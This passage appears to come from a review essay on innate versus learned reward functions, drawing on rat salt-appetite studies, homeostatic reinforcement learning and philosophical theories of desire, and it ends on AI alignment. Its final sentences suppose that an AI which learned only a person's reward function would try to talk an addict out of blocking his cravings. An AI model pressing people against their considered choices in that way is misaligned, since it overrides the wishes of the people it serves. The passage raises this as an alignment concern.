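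### Rewards that depend on the body

A glass of water is more rewarding to a thirsty person than to someone who isn't thirsty. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, even the taste of seawater becomes rewarding when the body is short of sodium. A fixed reward function can produce these changes if it takes the state of the body as an input.

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose such a rule. Each quantity that the body regulates, such as temperature or glucose, has an ideal level called a setpoint. The animal's drive is its overall distance from the setpoints:

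D = (Σ |h\* − h|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here h is the present level of a quantity, h\* is its setpoint, and n and m control how steeply the drive rises. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

If n is 4 and m is 2, the drive from a single need is the square of the shortfall. An animal that is 4 units short of water has a drive of 16. A drink that supplies 1 unit lowers this to 9, for a reward of 7. The same drink gives a reward of 1 to an animal that is only 1 unit short, and −1 to an animal that needs no water. The reward also depends on other needs, so if the first animal is 4 units short of food as well, its reward for the drink falls from 7 to about 4.3.

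Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal which maximises this reward, with later rewards discounted, also keeps its body as close as possible to the setpoints. For an animal that acts in discrete steps, with drives D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on, the proof takes one line:

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal cannot change its starting drive, D₀, so it can raise its return only by lowering the later drives. If γ is 1, all the drives cancel except the first and last, so a drink today brings no more total reward than a drink after days of dangerous thirst. Keramati and Gutkin offer this as a reason why animals discount the future. But the argument depends on defining reward as a change in drive. If the animal instead received a penalty equal to its drive at every step, it would have good reason to drink at once, with or without discounting.

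### Salt

Some things may not be rewarding to an animal until its body needs them. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational ‘‘Wanting’’*, trained rats by sliding a certain metal lever out of the wall just before water about three times as salty as the sea flowed into their mouths through a tube. Pressing the lever made no difference, and the rats learned to keep away from it.

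After at least 50 of these pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe shortage of sodium, a condition new to these animals. The next day the lever came out again, but without the salt water. The rats went straight to it, sniffed it and nibbled it, although the salt water had always tasted disgusting to them. They were no keener than before on a lever that signalled sugar, and they still ignored one that signalled nothing. Once their sodium levels had recovered, they were much less attracted to the salt lever.

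A learner that stores a single value for each cue cannot do this. Its value for the lever would be negative from all the bad experiences, and would stay negative until it tasted the salt again and liked it. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, suggest that the brain learns a separate value for each type of reward and combines them according to present needs:

V = m₁V₁ + m₂V₂ + …

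Each V is the amount of one type of reward that a cue predicts, and each m is how much the animal currently wants that type. Suppose the lever predicts 1 unit of salt, and m for salt is −1 normally and +2 in a shortage. The lever's value rises from −1 to +2 as soon as the animal runs short of salt, with no new learning.

Planning could produce the same jump if a rat remembers that the lever means salt and works out what salt is worth to it now. Millidge and colleagues prefer their model because it is simpler, and because fruit flies, which have no cortex to plan with, also adjust their behaviour to their needs. The model predicts that some dopamine neurons should respond more to one type of reward than to another. In recordings of only 19 neurons, all from one monkey, some responded most to signs of banana and others to signs of juice. Millidge and colleagues call the test preliminary.

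Whichever mechanism is right, the rats had no experience from which to learn that salt is good in a shortage, so they must have been born with that rule. This is some of the clearest evidence for an innate reward function in Byrnes's sense.

Not all behaviour adjusts so fast. Rigoli describes a 1992 experiment by Balleine in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. The experimenters then fed some of them until they were full. As long as no food came, the full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones. They stopped only after they received food while full and discovered how little they wanted it. These rats apparently relied on an outdated stored estimate of what food was worth. An animal's reward function in Rigoli's sense can therefore lag behind its reward function in Byrnes's sense.

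### Goals that make things rewarding

Juechems and Summerfield extend the idea of setpoints from the body to the mind. People work hard to finish a puzzle or climb a mountain when the only apparent reward is having done it, and sometimes carry on when they know finishing will leave them worse off. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people learn setpoints for things like financial security, moral worth and health, and that the feeling of reward comes from getting closer to them. This explains why a goal motivates someone who has it, but is less helpful in explaining why people acquire some goals and not others. If nearly everyone comes to want respect and almost nobody comes to want a large collection of bus tickets, something must favour respect from the start.

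Goals can also change how rewarding a fixed sum of money is. Winning $1 feels much better when the alternative was nothing than when it was $10. One explanation is that the brain rescales each amount to fit the range on offer. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, propose that people make getting the better outcome their goal and find success rewarding. Across seven studies, their model explained people's choices at least as well as the rescaling account did. It might also explain why people in the 2015 experiment that Hayden and Niv discuss preferred the better of two losing options to the worse of two winning ones.

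An instruction can be enough to make something rewarding. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2026) describes an experiment in which people learned by trial and error which of three keys to press for each of six pictures. In some rounds, a correct answer earned a point. In others, a correct answer produced an abstract image that the experimenters had labelled "goal" at the start of the trial, and a wrong answer produced one labelled "nongoal". People learned from the images, though less well than from points. They also did worse as the number of different image pairs in a round rose from one to four, even though they never had to remember more than one pair at a time.

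Another experiment used geometric figures. In some rounds, a simple rule identified the goals, such as "every goal is a solid shape". In others, people had to consider shape, colour and filling together. People learned better when there was a simple rule, even though the number of goal figures was the same. Molinaro and Collins conclude that people first hold a new goal in working memory, which leaves less room for learning the task, and then condense it into a rule they can apply without effort.

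They describe goals of this kind as a third class of rewards, alongside innate ones and those learned by association. In Rigoli's sense, the label gave people a new reward before the image had predicted anything. Byrnes could answer that the image only showed people they had succeeded, and that the real reward was achieving what they set out to do or pleasing an experimenter. The experiments were not designed to separate these explanations.

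Butlin's *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, which also uses "reward function" for something innate, gives two reasons to doubt that humans have one. People seem to learn values through several systems, and if each system has its own reward function, then nobody has just one. Reinforcement learning may also be a poor model of how people learn and choose, in which case they may have no reward function at all. The salt experiment is strong evidence that mammals have some innate rewards. There is much weaker evidence that the brain adds all of these rewards up into one number, and in the model of Millidge and colleagues, each type of reward trains its own value.

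### Rewards for thoughts

Most reward functions in AI depend on what an agent does and what happens in the world. Byrnes thinks human rewards can also come from thoughts alone. Suppose someone important made a confusing remark to you an hour ago, and you have only now realised it was a compliment. You feel the pleasure now, although nothing outside your head has changed.

Byrnes uses a spider to explain how this might work. Evolution could build in a penalty for seeing a big spider, but not for knowing that one is behind you, because no sense organ detects that. If the penalty covered only the sight, people would learn to avoid it by closing their eyes. Byrnes proposes that the brain trains a detector on cases where the spider is in view, and that this detector then also responds to the thought of a spider and triggers a real penalty. He thinks compassion works similarly. A detector learns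 about other people's feelings when those people are present, stops learning when they are absent, and continues to respond to thoughts about them.

This makes the two meanings of "reward function" harder to separate. On this account, the rule that trains the brain is innate, but it takes input from something the brain has learned.

Byrnes gives special importance to approval. People enjoy being admired, and they can get a faint version of the same reward by imagining how they would look to someone they admire. He guesses that some people do this thousands of times a day, and that pride is one name for the result. A teenager whose friends like baggy jeans feels a little pride when he puts on a pair, even if he is alone. This hypothesis would explain why people keep promises that no one else will ever hear about, but Byrnes admits that nobody knows how this part of the human reward function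 works.

### Is wanting something the same as finding it rewarding?

The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder think a person's reward function describes what they want. Their reward theory of desire, published in 2014, is an alternative to the common view that to want something is to be disposed to bring it about. Warren Quinn had challenged that view with an imaginary man who turns on every radio he comes across. The man gets no pleasure from this and can give no reason for it, so it seems wrong to say he wants the radios on.

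Arpaly and Schroeder say that you want something for its own sake if your brain's reward system treats it as a reward, meaning that getting it can trigger reinforcement learning. If a novice dancer's brain produces a learning signal when his partner smiles at a well-timed step, then the dancer wants the smile, or the approval it stands for, but he doesn't have to want the signal itself.

Pober (2025), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, accepts that desires are states of the reward system but thinks Arpaly and Schroeder chose the wrong state. Marge expects to hate frogs' legs, tries them to be polite, and loves them. Homer's mouth waters at the sight of a chocolate bar he adored as a child, but when he bites into it he finds it far too sweet. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, Marge wanted frogs' legs all along and Homer did not want the chocolate. They could reply that Marge had always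 wanted a certain taste and didn't know that frogs' legs had it. Pober finds it more natural to say that Homer wanted the chocolate, and that Marge began to want frogs' legs once she had tried them. He therefore identifies wanting something with the reward system's prediction that it will be rewarding. In reinforcement learning terms, this moves desires from the reward function to something like the value function.

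His main argument is that a desire has to move someone to act before she has what she wants, when her brain can only predict the reward. This is a good reason to think that predictions drive action. But Arpaly and Schroeder could answer that the rewards a person actually receives determine which predictions survive, which is why Homer probably won't buy that chocolate bar again.

Arpaly and Schroeder object that a prediction can be true or false, whereas a desire cannot. Pober replies that a belief and a desire can have the same content and differ in what a person does with them. For example, a person might believe it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow and also want it to be. She should give up the belief if it turns out cloudy, but she would use a machine that controlled the weather, if she had one, to satisfy the desire.

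The choice between the theories affects how much we should blame people for addiction. Addictive drugs make the reward system predict far more reward than they deliver. Arpaly and Schroeder argue that this excess prediction pushes the addict toward the drug but is not part of his desire for it, so he is less to blame than someone who wanted the drug that much. If wanting is prediction, as Pober thinks, the excess is part of the desire, and this argument for leniency fails.

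### The experience machine and the mathematician's drug

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any simulated experiences they liked for the rest of their lives. People usually say they would refuse to get in. Similarly, suppose a mathematician has spent years on a problem, and someone offers her a drug that will make her feel, for an afternoon, exactly as if she had solved it. If she wanted reward for its own sake, she would have every reason to accept, but many mathematicians would surely say no.

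The reward theory of desire can explain her refusal. The thought that she has solved the problem triggers the reward in her brain, so what she wants is to have solved it. The drug would give her the feeling without solving the problem.

Byrnes explains such refusals by the difference between the reward function and the value function. In *Reward Function Design*, his example is people who avoid a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicts. Their reward function would give the drug a positive reward, but only after they took it. They decide using their value function, which gives the drug a negative value. Suppose a very simple learner estimates the drug's value at −5, the true reward is 10, and each dose corrects 30 per cent of the error. The estimate rises to −0.5 after one dose and to 2.65 after a second, at which point the learner wants the drug. People who avoid the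 first dose may be right that taking it would lead them to want more.

Turner's argument about the robot that cares about tidy rooms leads to a similar answer. The mathematician has come to care about theorems, and she can foresee that the drug might make her care about them less.

A cognitive neuroscientist who now works on AI alignment takes nearly the opposite view. On this view, people plan their important decisions and do pursue reward, but badly. Someone considering the experience machine pictures the family she would leave behind, and that vivid image outweighs decades of pleasure that she pictures much less clearly. A more capable reasoner would weigh the two properly and be more likely to get in.

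The mathematician's drug helps test this last explanation, because it takes only an afternoon and she wouldn't have to abandon anyone. If she still refuses, the reason can't be that she imagines her family grieving. But if Byrnes is right about pride, refusing could be rewarding too, because she can imagine colleagues she admires thinking well of her. She would then be choosing what is most rewarding at that moment over a much larger reward later. So it is hard to prove from a single refusal that a person does not care about reward.

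Butlin discusses the experience machine because he wants to know whether human reward functions would be a good thing for AI systems to learn. One proposal for making these systems safe is to have them learn what people value and then promote it. He asks whether a life that scored highly on a human reward function would be good for the person living it. Such a life would probably contain plenty of food, close relationships and little pain. It would also include some knowledge and achievement if, as some researchers believe, making progress in learning is itself rewarding.

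If the reward is a signal inside the body, as in Singh and colleagues' picture of an animal, then electrical stimulation of the brain could produce a perfect score. If reward is simply pleasure, a life in the experience machine would score very well. These shortcuts are a problem because Butlin's test counts against any target on which such lives score highly.

Some people go further than refusing a reward and stop it from being rewarding. Byrnes mentions opioid addicts who take naltrexone, a drug that blocks the effects of opioids. An addict who does this lets his learned desires overrule what his brain was built to reward, so a machine that had learned only his reward function would try to talk him out of taking naltrexone.
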